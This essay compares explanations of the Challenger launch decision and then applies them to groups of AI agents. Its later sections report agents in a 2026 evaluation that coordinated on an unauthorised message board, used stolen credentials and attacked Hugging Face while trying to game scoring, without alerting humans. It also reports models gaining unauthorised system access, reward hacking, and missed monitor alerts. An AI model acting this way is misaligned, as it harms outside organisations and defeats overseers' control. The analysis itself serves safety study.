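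The advice already reflected the standard Vaughan described. Roger Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with earlier flights because tests had shown that the O-ring kept contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds. That reassured him under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had". He was objecting to a launch outside the range of accepted experience, not to flying with a joint that let gas through. Under the original design standard, which allowed no erosion, he could have argued against launching at any temperature. His narrower objection depended on whether 53°F was a meaningful limit, which Marshall's managers disputed.

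Mulloy also argued from past flights. A month later, he explained his remark about waiting until April by saying that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of launch, after NASA had flown successfully 24 times with the existing ones. He had reason to make the remark sound technical, but his explanation matches what he had told readiness reviews throughout 1985. A desire for agreement explains little of his reply, since he was openly disagreeing with his contractor.

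It also seems unlikely that the managers missed the warning because Boisjoly phrased it mildly. Vaughan found that managers and engineers at NASA expressed serious concern through understatement, saying that something would lead to "a long day" or "a bad day". Boisjoly's phrase "away from goodness" was similar, so people who spoke that way at work could probably tell that he was worried.

The inherited standard cannot explain the reversal by itself. It was in force all evening, and Lund and Kilminster knew the flight history when they first advised against launching. Marshall then challenged their recommendation, and Thiokol held a caucus before reversing it, so any explanation has to show how the challenge and the caucus changed the outcome.

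### How the demand for numbers worked

Vaughan attributes the challenge to an engineering culture at NASA that gave more weight to measurements than to judgement. The exchange over test data supports her. People on the call twice asked Boisjoly for data, and he had none beyond what he had shown them. Mulloy could cite the two small-scale tests at 30°F, although he later confirmed to Sally Ride that they had not used an actual joint. The test results thus counted for more than an explanation of how the real joint moved, even though the test rig did not open the way the joint did.

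In her book, Vaughan wrote that the burden of proof had moved "because the contractor position shifted". Thiokol had certified the motor as ready, so it had to justify changing its position. Allinson (1998) rejects this in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of the book. He argues that the burden always rests on whoever wants to change the status quo. The shuttle was on the pad, so those who wanted to launch it had to show that it was safe. He adds, much as Richard Feynman had, that nobody could have proved the launch completely unsafe.

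Allinson is right about where the burden of proof should have been, but this does not refute Vaughan's account of why it moved. Allinson takes the status quo to be a shuttle on the ground, whereas Marshall's managers, with every certificate signed by 15 January and the countdown under way, took it to be a launch the next morning. Their view is a plausible cause of the reversal, and it does not require anyone to have wanted agreement.

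Vaughan's explanation is weaker for what happened after the caucus, when Thiokol changed its position a second time and George Hardy asked only for the new recommendation in writing. The rules of evidence help explain why the engineers lost, but Marshall's managers applied those rules more strictly to arguments against launching than to arguments for it.

### The caucus and Lund's change of mind

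The teleconference as a whole was a poor candidate for groupthink. It linked 34 people from two organizations at three sites, and they spent much of the evening arguing. Astronomy suggests that NASA stereotyped the engineers as outsiders because they came from an outside firm. But by that reasoning, Thiokol's managers, who reversed the advice, were also outsiders to a cohesive NASA group.

A defender of groupthink can reply by choosing a smaller group. Janis did this with Watergate. After Bertram Raven pointed out that many of Nixon's aides disliked each other, Janis answered, according to Esser, that a core of five men had been cohesive when they made the decisions. The corresponding group in Utah was Mason, Kilminster, Lund and Calvin Wiggins. They were senior colleagues under stress, and their leader had already said a management decision was necessary.

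The caucus is the best place to look for groupthink, but nobody has shown that the four managers were especially close. They were not isolated either, since about ten engineers took part and the two who knew the seals best had just explained why launching was dangerous. Janis's theory has to explain why the managers gave that warning so little weight. The part of the theory with the best experimental support, the effect of a leader making his preference known, does not require cohesion.

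Lund's change of mind is hard to classify. He told Commission investigators that Hardy's remark about being appalled "made me ponder of what I'd missed". On this account, he took a respected customer's reaction as evidence that his analysis was incomplete. People often defer to those they think know more, and they can do so without caring whether the group agrees. Lund may have wanted to seem open-minded rather than weak, but he made the comment while admitting that Marshall's reaction had affected him.

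Mason gave another reason, saying the caucus had brought out more clearly than before that an O-ring still sealed after testers cut 0.125 inch out of it. He saw this as a reason to worry less about damage to the primary ring. The finding was not new to the company, which had run the tests itself. The managers may have been sincerely persuaded by it, even though it concerned damage to the ring and did not answer Boisjoly's point that a cold ring might fail to seal in time.

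Lund and Mason remembered the final review as an unemotional, rational discussion of the engineering facts, while Boisjoly remembered that nobody would listen. These memories cannot show whether groupthink occurred, because people affected by it would also remember being rational.

### What the silence hid

Janis's supporters can point to several people who kept quiet. The Online Ethics Center lists Jack Kapp (Boisjoly's immediate superior), L.H. Sayer (the director of engineering design) and Boyd Brinton as saying nothing in the teleconference. Kapp had countersigned Boisjoly's July 1985 memo about the joint, yet Mason counted him as a supporter of the launch. Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, agreed with Boisjoly but did not confront management that night. Ten years later he said on *60 Minutes* that he felt he should have done more.

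Kapp's case comes close to what Janis called an illusion of unanimity. But Kapp's signature on a memo asking for a full-time team does not prove that he opposed this launch. Boisjoly acknowledged to the Commission that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision, but insisted that none had said so in the room. Vaughan found that some of the working engineers had favoured launching. Allinson writes that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against the flight, but there was no vote. The silence may have hidden support for the launch as well as opposition to it.

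When Stanley Reinartz asked for other views, Boisjoly stayed silent because he was following a rule about who made decisions, as Vaughan's theory would predict. He had already argued his case, so he was not hiding a doubt to protect the group. Ben Powers, the Marshall engineer who agreed with Thiokol, fits Janis's theory better because the people in Utah never learned his opinion. But Powers had told his superiors, so he may have thought it was their place to speak.

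### Why Level II did not know

Mulloy said he did not tell Arnold Aldrich about the objection because it was a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. Aldrich testified that information about the joint had bypassed his office before, which makes Mulloy's silence weaker evidence that he wanted to protect the launch decision. In the summer of 1985, Marshall and NASA headquarters reviewed the problem directly with each other, without involving Level II. When Marshall ordered new motor cases to test a different joint, the money also went directly between the centre and headquarters. Aldrich said that if he had been responsible for that budget, he would have known something was going on.

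This is good evidence for structural secrecy, since the gap existed long before anyone had to decide about the cold. News of the dispute also travelled quite freely within Marshall. The centre's director, William Lucas, and its head of engineering, James Kingsbury, heard about it at about 5 a.m. At about 8 a.m. Judson Lovingood told the deputy director, Jack Lee, that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. But Lucas, Kingsbury and Lee were not in the chain that led to the launch decision, and none of the news reached Aldrich.

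The reporting rules may have made it easier not to call Aldrich, but they did not prevent a call. Lovingood worked under the same rules and had suggested warning him the evening before, but Reinartz decided against it. Allinson argues that even if the rules did not require a report, a danger to seven lives was a reason to go beyond them. His point is more about responsibility than causes, but it also exposes a gap in Vaughan's explanation, because rules that permitted silence do not explain why people chose it.

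### Whether Janis's remedies would have helped

The evening already included some of what Janis recommended. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson criticized the plan to launch more knowledgeably than any appointed devil's advocate could have. Outside experts from Marshall also challenged Thiokol's reasoning, although they were challenging the case for delay. During the caucus, the three sites discussed the problem separately, as Janis advised. But afterwards they compared only their conclusions, so Thiokol did not hear about Powers, and Marshall did not hear that the engineers in Utah had continued to object.

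If Mason had led impartially, holding back his own view until Lund had restated the engineers' case, Lund might have kept to it. Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so one vice president's refusal to change the recommendation could have been enough to stop the launch.

A poll would probably have helped even more, since Lucas said after the accident that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. The vote might have been less one-sided, but even a divided vote would have shown that the agreement reported to him was false.

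A second-chance meeting the next day might have prevented a launch on the coldest morning simply by causing a delay, whatever people said at the meeting.

A poll corrects false impressions of agreement whether they come from social pressure or from a reporting system that drops details, so its usefulness here doesn't establish that groupthink was the cause. A different launch rule would also have worked, without changing anyone's behaviour in the meeting. If NASA had required positive evidence of safety before launching at temperatures outside past experience, Boisjoly's inability to provide numbers would have ended the discussion in his favour.

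### Power and the customer

Both theories assume that the managers sincerely misjudged the danger. A blunter explanation is that people with authority wanted to satisfy NASA and overrode those who objected. The Commission's fourth finding comes close to this, saying that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Even Columbia Magazine, in an article about normalization of deviance, describes Thiokol's managers as "pressured by NASA" when they overruled their engineers. *The Challenger Accident* notes that academic studies had attributed the failure to authoritarian management at Marshall as well as to groupthink.

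There is little dispute that Thiokol's managers used their rank to settle the matter. Boisjoly said that nobody polled him or asked him to contribute to the final chart, and he called the result "clearly a management decision". Mason testified to the same main facts, which fit groupthink poorly. Groupthink leads a group to play down disagreement to stay united, but Mason recognized the disagreement and took the decision away from the people who disagreed.

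Boisjoly later described this more harshly, writing in a curriculum vitae that the Online Ethics Center reproduces that the four senior managers "seized control of the meeting". In 1986 he had told the Commission that management was under a lot of pressure and had made a very tough decision, one he disagreed with. His testimony is probably the better guide to how he saw the managers that night, because he gave it within weeks and it was more generous to people he had reason to resent.

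The evidence that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation for NASA, their customer, is weaker. When a Commission member asked Boisjoly where the pressure on management came from, he pointed to NASA's comments. But he was describing what he had felt himself, and he said he could not speak for the managers. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, felt the pressure too, but he was in Florida during the caucus, so he was a good witness to Marshall's behaviour but not to Thiokol's reasons. His refusal to sign the recommendation shows that a Thiokol manager could resist the pressure.

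After hearing the remarks by Hardy and Mulloy, the managers changed their position, while the engineers who had argued against launching held theirs. Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him reconsider. Mason's account is hard to reconcile with this. He denied that the remarks had mattered much to him and thought they had probably affected the lower-level engineers more, since managers "deal with people" all the time.

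Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection counts against the idea that NASA forced the decision. A customer determined to get its way is unlikely to have offered its contractor a veto in front of more than 30 people. Thiokol may still have been accommodating NASA, because a company may try to please a customer who has not given an order. Hardy's promise also meant that Thiokol's managers would be solely responsible for disappointing NASA if they objected.

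### Perrow's objection to Vaughan

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader version of this argument in the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He had earlier proposed that some accidents are "normal" in systems so complex and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how small failures will interact. According to Allinson, Vaughan thought the *Challenger* disaster could be classed as a normal accident, but Perrow did not. Perrow objected that Vaughan had explained the decision by culture instead of power. Engineers had recognized the danger and warned of it, and managers had the authority to override them.

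His objection is strongest for the caucus. Everyone there worked in much the same engineering culture, yet they disagreed, and their positions in the company determined whose view prevailed. A theory based on shared beliefs therefore cannot explain the outcome of their dispute.

Vaughan's later writing suggests a reply. In *System Effects* she faulted the Commission for leaving out managers' power over engineers, and she traced NASA's budget and schedule to political decisions in Washington. For years before the caucus, in her view, power had shaped the choices about what NASA would pay for and what its engineers had time to test. Those choices put engineers who lacked data on cold O-rings at a disadvantage before any manager told them what to do.

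The reply explains persuasively how power shaped the engineers' position, but it does not fully answer Perrow because it leaves the choices managers made that night unexplained. Allinson presses this point, quoting Vaughan's statement that the participants' behaviour was "scripted in advance" and saying that she turned them into cogs in a machine. *System Effects* takes a more flexible position, adopting the political scientist Robert Jervis's view that structure strongly influences what people do but does not fully determine it, and that individual choice and chance matter too. The record supports this later position better, since McDonald would not sign the recommendation and Lovingood proposed warning Aldrich, although both worked in the culture that had supposedly scripted their behaviour.

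Allinson also asks for whom the "acceptable risk" was acceptable. Nobody had told the crew about the O-ring problem, so they could not accept or refuse the risk. Vaughan explains how specialists came to accept the damage and why the risk seemed ordinary to them, but the crew, who would die if the specialists were wrong, had no part in that process. Their exclusion is a question of power, whichever theory best explains the caucus.

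Power does not explain why Mason chose to launch, however. He could have used the same authority to support his engineers, and Marshall had said that it would accept a refusal. The explanation also depends on what he believed or wanted. Normalization could have led him to believe that the joint would hold, and Thiokol's relationship with its customer could have made him want to say yes. Both would have pushed him toward launching, so it is impossible to tell from his decision which mattered more.

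### Combining the explanations

*Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006), a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, uses both theories to examine NASA's culture at the time of the two shuttle accidents. It covers risk acceptance and normalization of deviance, groupthink, and the problem of "proving a negative" under separate headings. These factors fit together in a sequence in the *Challenger* decision.

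After years of accepting O-ring damage, managers no longer treated it as a reason to stop, and anyone who wanted a delay had to show that the next flight would be worse than the earlier ones. Marshall's managers applied this standard when they challenged Thiokol, and the engineers could not meet it. In the caucus, Mason's lead and the customer's reaction then led Lund to reverse the recommendation that had been the formal obstacle to launching. The reporting rules and Reinartz's decision not to call Aldrich kept the dispute from people who might have intervened.

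Normalization and pressure in the caucus explain different parts of the decision. Normalization explains why O-ring damage no longer stopped a launch, but not why Lund changed his mind between about 10:30 and 11 p.m. Pressure in the caucus explains his change, but not why Mulloy and Hardy already thought the joint was safe, since they were in other states and could not hear the caucus. Neither explains why nobody told Aldrich about the dispute.

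A combined explanation can fit too easily, since almost any bad decision involves some history, some pressure and some poor communication. It is useful only if evidence could count against its parts. If Mulloy or Mason had privately expected the joint to fail, normalization would not explain why they went ahead. If Lund had decided to support the launch before Mason asked him to put on his management hat, pressure from Mason would not explain his reversal. The testimony is evidence against both possibilities, because Mulloy and Mason defended the joint at length and Lund appeared reluctant until Mason turned to him.

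Even in the caucus, the combined explanation requires less of Janis's theory than the word "groupthink" suggests. It requires only a leader with a clear preference and a subordinate who gave way, which could happen in a group with no special loyalty among its members. Lund may have given way to keep the peace, to obey his superior or because he had come to doubt his own analysis, and his testimony does not show which.

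## Conformity and shared errors in groups of AI agents

Pressure like that in Thiokol's caucus might also arise among AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, often alongside other agents. In an AI-run organization, agents would do most of the work, make most operating decisions and review one another. A safety approval there might rest on several agents agreeing, and its value would depend on why they agreed.

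### Which of Janis's conditions carry over

| Janis's condition | Possible counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Developers can label agents as members of a group, and agents sometimes write as if they belong to one. |
| Insulation | Developers often cut agents off from outside information on purpose. |
| A leader who promotes an answer | A coordinating agent can state its answer before the others respond. |
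| No procedure for comparing options | This depends on the workflow the developers write. |
| Similar backgrounds | Copies of one model have exactly the same training. |
| Threat, with little hope of a better solution | An agent can face a deadline or an impossible task, but nobody has shown that it feels stress. |
| Low self-esteem after failure | There is no clear counterpart, though a record of failed attempts may affect what an agent does next. |

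Similarity among members is the part of the Challenger analysis that applies best to groups of AI agents, since five copies of one program are more alike than the members of any human committee. The analysis applies least well to motives, because Robert Lund had a career, a superior and a major customer to consider, while an agent has no salary to lose and usually no history with the other agents.

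An agent may still defer to authority without fear or loyalty, because models learn from text written by people, who often defer to it. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical questions with hints toward wrong answers. The models yielded more when the supposed source of the hint was more expert, although nobody had told them to rank the sources.

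### Deference to a superior

The experiment closest to Lund's position comes from Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*. They had ten recent models play a reviewer in a simulated company. Someone reported an incident and blamed an outside vendor, but the evidence showed the cause was internal. The reviewers endorsed the false claim in 1.7 percent of runs when the reporter was an intern, and in 20 percent when the reporter was a vice president with power over the reviewer.

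The reviewers facing the vice president also opened fewer of the evidence records. In the caucus, by contrast, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson showed the managers the evidence, and the managers discounted it. Two of the models produced 14 of the 24 false endorsements, and four produced none.

Ma and colleagues then tested the vice president's title separately from the vice president's power over the reviewer. In 48 further runs, the power raised the rate of wrong conclusions from 29 to 54 percent, but the title alone did not raise it. With so few runs, a difference this large could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. If the effect is real, agents can act like employees who fear for their jobs, whatever causes the behaviour.

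Adding an independent check of the evidence to the workflow, before the reviewer's conclusion entered the official record, reduced false endorsements to zero in 20 runs, though this test used only one model.

A leader can have an even larger effect when each agent passes its work to the next. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that handled clinical cases in sequence, with the third agent giving a biased recommendation. The group made no errors without any special cue, but it was always wrong when the prompts for the last two agents stressed the third agent's experience, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

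### Agreement with a majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often abandon an obviously correct answer when everyone else in a group gives the same wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, adapted his method to 23 publicly released models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading answers that Hussain and Nielbo had written but presented as coming from other models.

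The table shows the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to the group's wrong answer. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, GPQA tests difficult science in the same format, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions without answer options.

| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
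| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct answers that models gave up were probably lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that models had kept when one peer was wrong. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7 percent of these on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA.

Models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 1.8 percent in the steadiest model to 83.7 percent in the least steady, and a model's size did not predict its rate. Models conformed most on questions whose answers they could not check, such as dates and numbers. The managers at Thiokol were in a similar position, since nobody had tested the full joint at the temperatures expected for the launch.

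Janis's best-known remedy, the devil's advocate, had almost no effect when the advocate contradicted the majority with a second wrong answer. The models kept only 1.5 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. A dissenter who gave the correct answer helped much more. This suggests that dissent helped because of its content, and an agent told to disagree may have nothing useful to add.

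Other instructions made models more stubborn, even when they were wrong. The most effective one, which asked a model to reflect before answering, preserved 7.9 points of correct answers on MMLU but made models 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when they were wrong and the group was right. Five different instructions had much the same tradeoff, including one that Hussain and Nielbo had designed to avoid it.

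The exception was asking a model to work through the question step by step. This improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the model could derive the answer itself. It changed neither figure much in subjects that depend on recall.

### Group labels and private doubts

In experiments on people, cohesion was the part of Janis's theory with the weakest support. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested something similar to cohesion, shared group membership, by showing 12 models seven wrong answers from others. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. This rose to 16.7 percent when the others were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they were labeled as members of a different one. Even meaningless "blue" and "green" group labels had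 an effect.

A comparable experiment on people in 1990 found much larger differences: conformity was 32 percent without labels, 58 percent with the person's own group and 8 percent with another group. A group label can therefore affect agents much as loyalty would, but they favour their own group only weakly. Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the agents' conformity without labels, to 6.7 percent, and removed most of the effect of group membership.

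Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's own group had no effect, which seems to conflict with the dissenter's success in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. The two studies used different models, questions and group sizes, and only one labelled the groups. Relying on a single dissenting agent to correct a group's decision would be unwise until someone has explained why the results differed.

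Researchers can look for something like Janis's self-censorship in a model's internal activity, which might show doubts that are missing from its answers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models that conformed to a majority still represented their original premise, although this representation was weakest in Llama, which conformed 90 percent of the time. Joswin and colleagues found instead that a hint from an authority overwrote the model's representation of the correct answer late in processing. If both results are right, only some agents that conform keep their original view, which a separate question might recover.

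### Errors that agents share without any pressure

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without seeing one another's work. If a model's training has left it unable to recognize a fault, its copies will probably miss the fault too. Models from different companies may miss it as well, since they learn from much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantial across two large sets of test results, and higher between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a direct connection between the two models. The link with accuracy makes it harder to choose models as reviewers, because the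 best individual models may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

A majority vote does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote could not identify which model that was.

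Suppose that five agents review a faulty component and that each misses the fault 20 percent of the time. The chance that all five approve it depends on how their errors are related:

| How the reviewers err | Chance that all five miss the fault |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032% |
| Identically | 0.2, or 20% |
| As one reviewer half the time, independently otherwise | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.100, or about 10% |

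Out of 10,000 faulty components, independent reviewers would pass about three, identical reviewers 2,000, and the mixed group about 1,000. Doubling the mixed group to ten reviewers would still let about 10 percent of faults through, because extra reviewers don't help when they all act identically. Even if they acted identically only 1 percent of the time, they would miss about 0.23 percent of faults, seven times as many as independent reviewers.

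The same example shows roughly how much conformity could add to the risk of missing a fault. Suppose the reviewers err independently but work in sequence, and each can read the earlier verdicts. Suppose also that when everyone so far has missed the fault, a reviewer who would have caught it switches to the majority's view 22.8 percent of the time, the MMLU rate for four wrong peers. Each later reviewer then misses the fault with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.228, or about 0.38, and all five miss it in 0.2 × 0.38⁴, or about 0.4 percent of cases. At the SimpleQA rate of 71 percent, all five miss it in about 7 percent of cases. Conformity therefore adds the most risk when reviewers cannot check the answer, while a shared blind spot adds risk whether or not they can.

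An error shared by AI agents is closer to Diane Vaughan's explanation of *Challenger*, normalization of deviance, than to Janis's groupthink, because the mistake exists before the discussion starts. The booster specialists developed their shared mistake over years of reviews, while copies of a model have the same errors from the start. Developers can distinguish shared error from conformity by recording each agent's answer before it sees the others. If the agents are already wrong in the same way, keeping them apart will not help, and correcting the error requires a physical test, new evidence or a reviewer with different weaknesses.

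### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks, intending each agent to work alone. Many found a way to communicate, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on site studying what the agents had written. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

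About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

The agents' reasoning text often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Objections rarely changed what they did:

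- One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it entirely.
- Another limited what it would do to Hugging Face's systems but continued to use stolen credentials.
- A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. METR thought the agent that cast the veto had probably joined the attack anyway.
- None tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent even considered it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead.

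To study motives, the investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in how the test was scored, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group. The categories overlapped. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

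On these figures, most agents joined because they expected the attack to help them pass the test. But agents sometimes used the behaviour of others to justify taking part. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue.

Social pressure was clearer in a side project where agents recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that it should "obey collective", and then tried to delay. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and by the end of its reasoning text the agent had agreed. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment after considering the harm to its own task.

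These exchanges look more like groupthink than anything in the laboratory studies, but the agents' shared disposition could explain most of the attack. About 95 percent of them were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise attributes the incident mainly to that model, and adds that the agents were running under reduced safeguards. The agents had similar tasks, many of which were impossible, and many of the agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. One agent set up the main message board without knowing that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier.

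The 90 percent figure also covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Participation rose from about 20 percent after one agent reported a method that worked, so the agents that joined afterward may have been responding to a better chance of success, to the growing number of participants, or to both.

The agents also shared a mistaken assumption. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have passed the test, but they thought the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up. They had taken the assumption from a published paper about the test and repeated it on the board, so it is hard to say how many would have made the same mistake alone.

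The agents rationalized and put pressure on one another, as Janis would have predicted, but they also argued openly and did not override the one clear veto. To find out whether being in a group made them more willing to attack, researchers would have to give the same model the same opportunity alone, among peers that joined in, and among peers that refused. METR could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access.

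## Drifting safety limits and lost warnings in AI organizations

People have drawn two claims about AI from Vaughan's account of *Challenger*. One is that the people making decisions at companies building AI are already normalizing deviance. The other is that organizations run by AI agents would do the same. Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the other, because a company's staff could become careless while its agents keep to fixed rules, or the reverse.

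### The argument that AI companies are normalizing deviance

In the December 2025 Embrace The Red essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, security researcher Johann Rehberger starts from the premise that nobody can fully trust a language model's output. The model may be wrong, or an attacker may have steered it by hiding instructions in text it reads, which is called prompt injection. A safe system would therefore check the output before acting on it. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly skip the check because things usually go well without it. A shortcut meant to be temporary becomes normal practice, and eventually people forget why the check existed.

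He points out that vendors urge customers to use agents while warning that the same agents might compromise their systems. Willison (2025), recommending the essay in his blog post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm.

Rehberger describes an industry's habits but has no record of individual decisions like the one Diane Vaughan used to show which damage the booster specialists accepted at each review. The vendors' warnings also resemble NASA's waivers more than a forgotten rule, since the vendors noticed the risk and decided to sell the product anyway.

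Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a more systematic case. They compare *Challenger* with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms that they also see in AI companies:

- Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want caution have to prove their case.
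- When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company gains confidence in both the model and the tests.
- Safety staff, product staff and leaders work in separate groups, so a worrying result may not reach the people who decide.
- Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration.

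Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence of normalization exists only after a disaster. Until then, they can show that conditions in AI companies fit the pattern, but "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but both could also happen in organizations that were learning. The comparison with hardware is also imperfect, since engineers could remove an O-ring and measure it. AI companies also know far more about their risks than NASA did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, though they concede that this is hard to verify.

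Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test, which they leave to future researchers. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but should follow competitive events and become more permissive if it is normalizing deviance. The events of 2026 allow a rough version of this test.

### Warnings that companies missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed some. Anthropic later reported that in August its staff, while collecting transcripts for METR, found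 a fourth incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first note on an unauthorized message board on 12 May, and an internal team noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to agents using the board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

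In early July the agents' activity knocked out the server that held the board. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response did not know about the board, and agents had a new one running by 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

Structural secrecy explains much of this, because one team's observation in May did not reach the people who needed it in July, and nobody had to hide it for that to happen. The decision of 27 June is closer to normalization, since staff saw agents breaking the rules and let the test continue. But a single decision does not show that OpenAI's limit had drifted. That would require earlier cases that staff had cited as precedents, and the company's account describes none.

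Anthropic's training process offers a better example. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in constructed environments, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In some, a model could score well by cheating. Automated monitors flagged such environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, so models kept training in those environments. Anthropic does not explain the dismissals, though overwork is a plausible reason.

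Anthropic had also seen milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents and described them in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. One model, for example, had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. The company thus knew of a weakness, documented it and went on to build more capable models, roughly as NASA documented erosion and kept flying. But Anthropic later measured one part of the problem, the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, and found that it had generally declined across its production models, so the weakness was not simply growing while people got used to it.

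Both companies had monitoring that they did not fully apply to their evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the companies had applied it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include evaluations. As with the O-rings, the attention a problem received depended on how people had classified it.

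### Pauses and changes of mind

The best evidence against normalization is that both companies stopped valuable work. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) called this the second halt in three months and reported that OpenAI expected to need more.

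Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI said training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

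A pause after a public embarrassment is fairly weak evidence that an organization hasn't normalized a danger, because it might stop anyway once the danger was in the news. NASA grounded the shuttle for faults it recognized as serious but kept flying with eroded O-rings. Pauses show that a company will make sacrifices for safety once it is alarmed, but they don't show how much it takes to alarm it.

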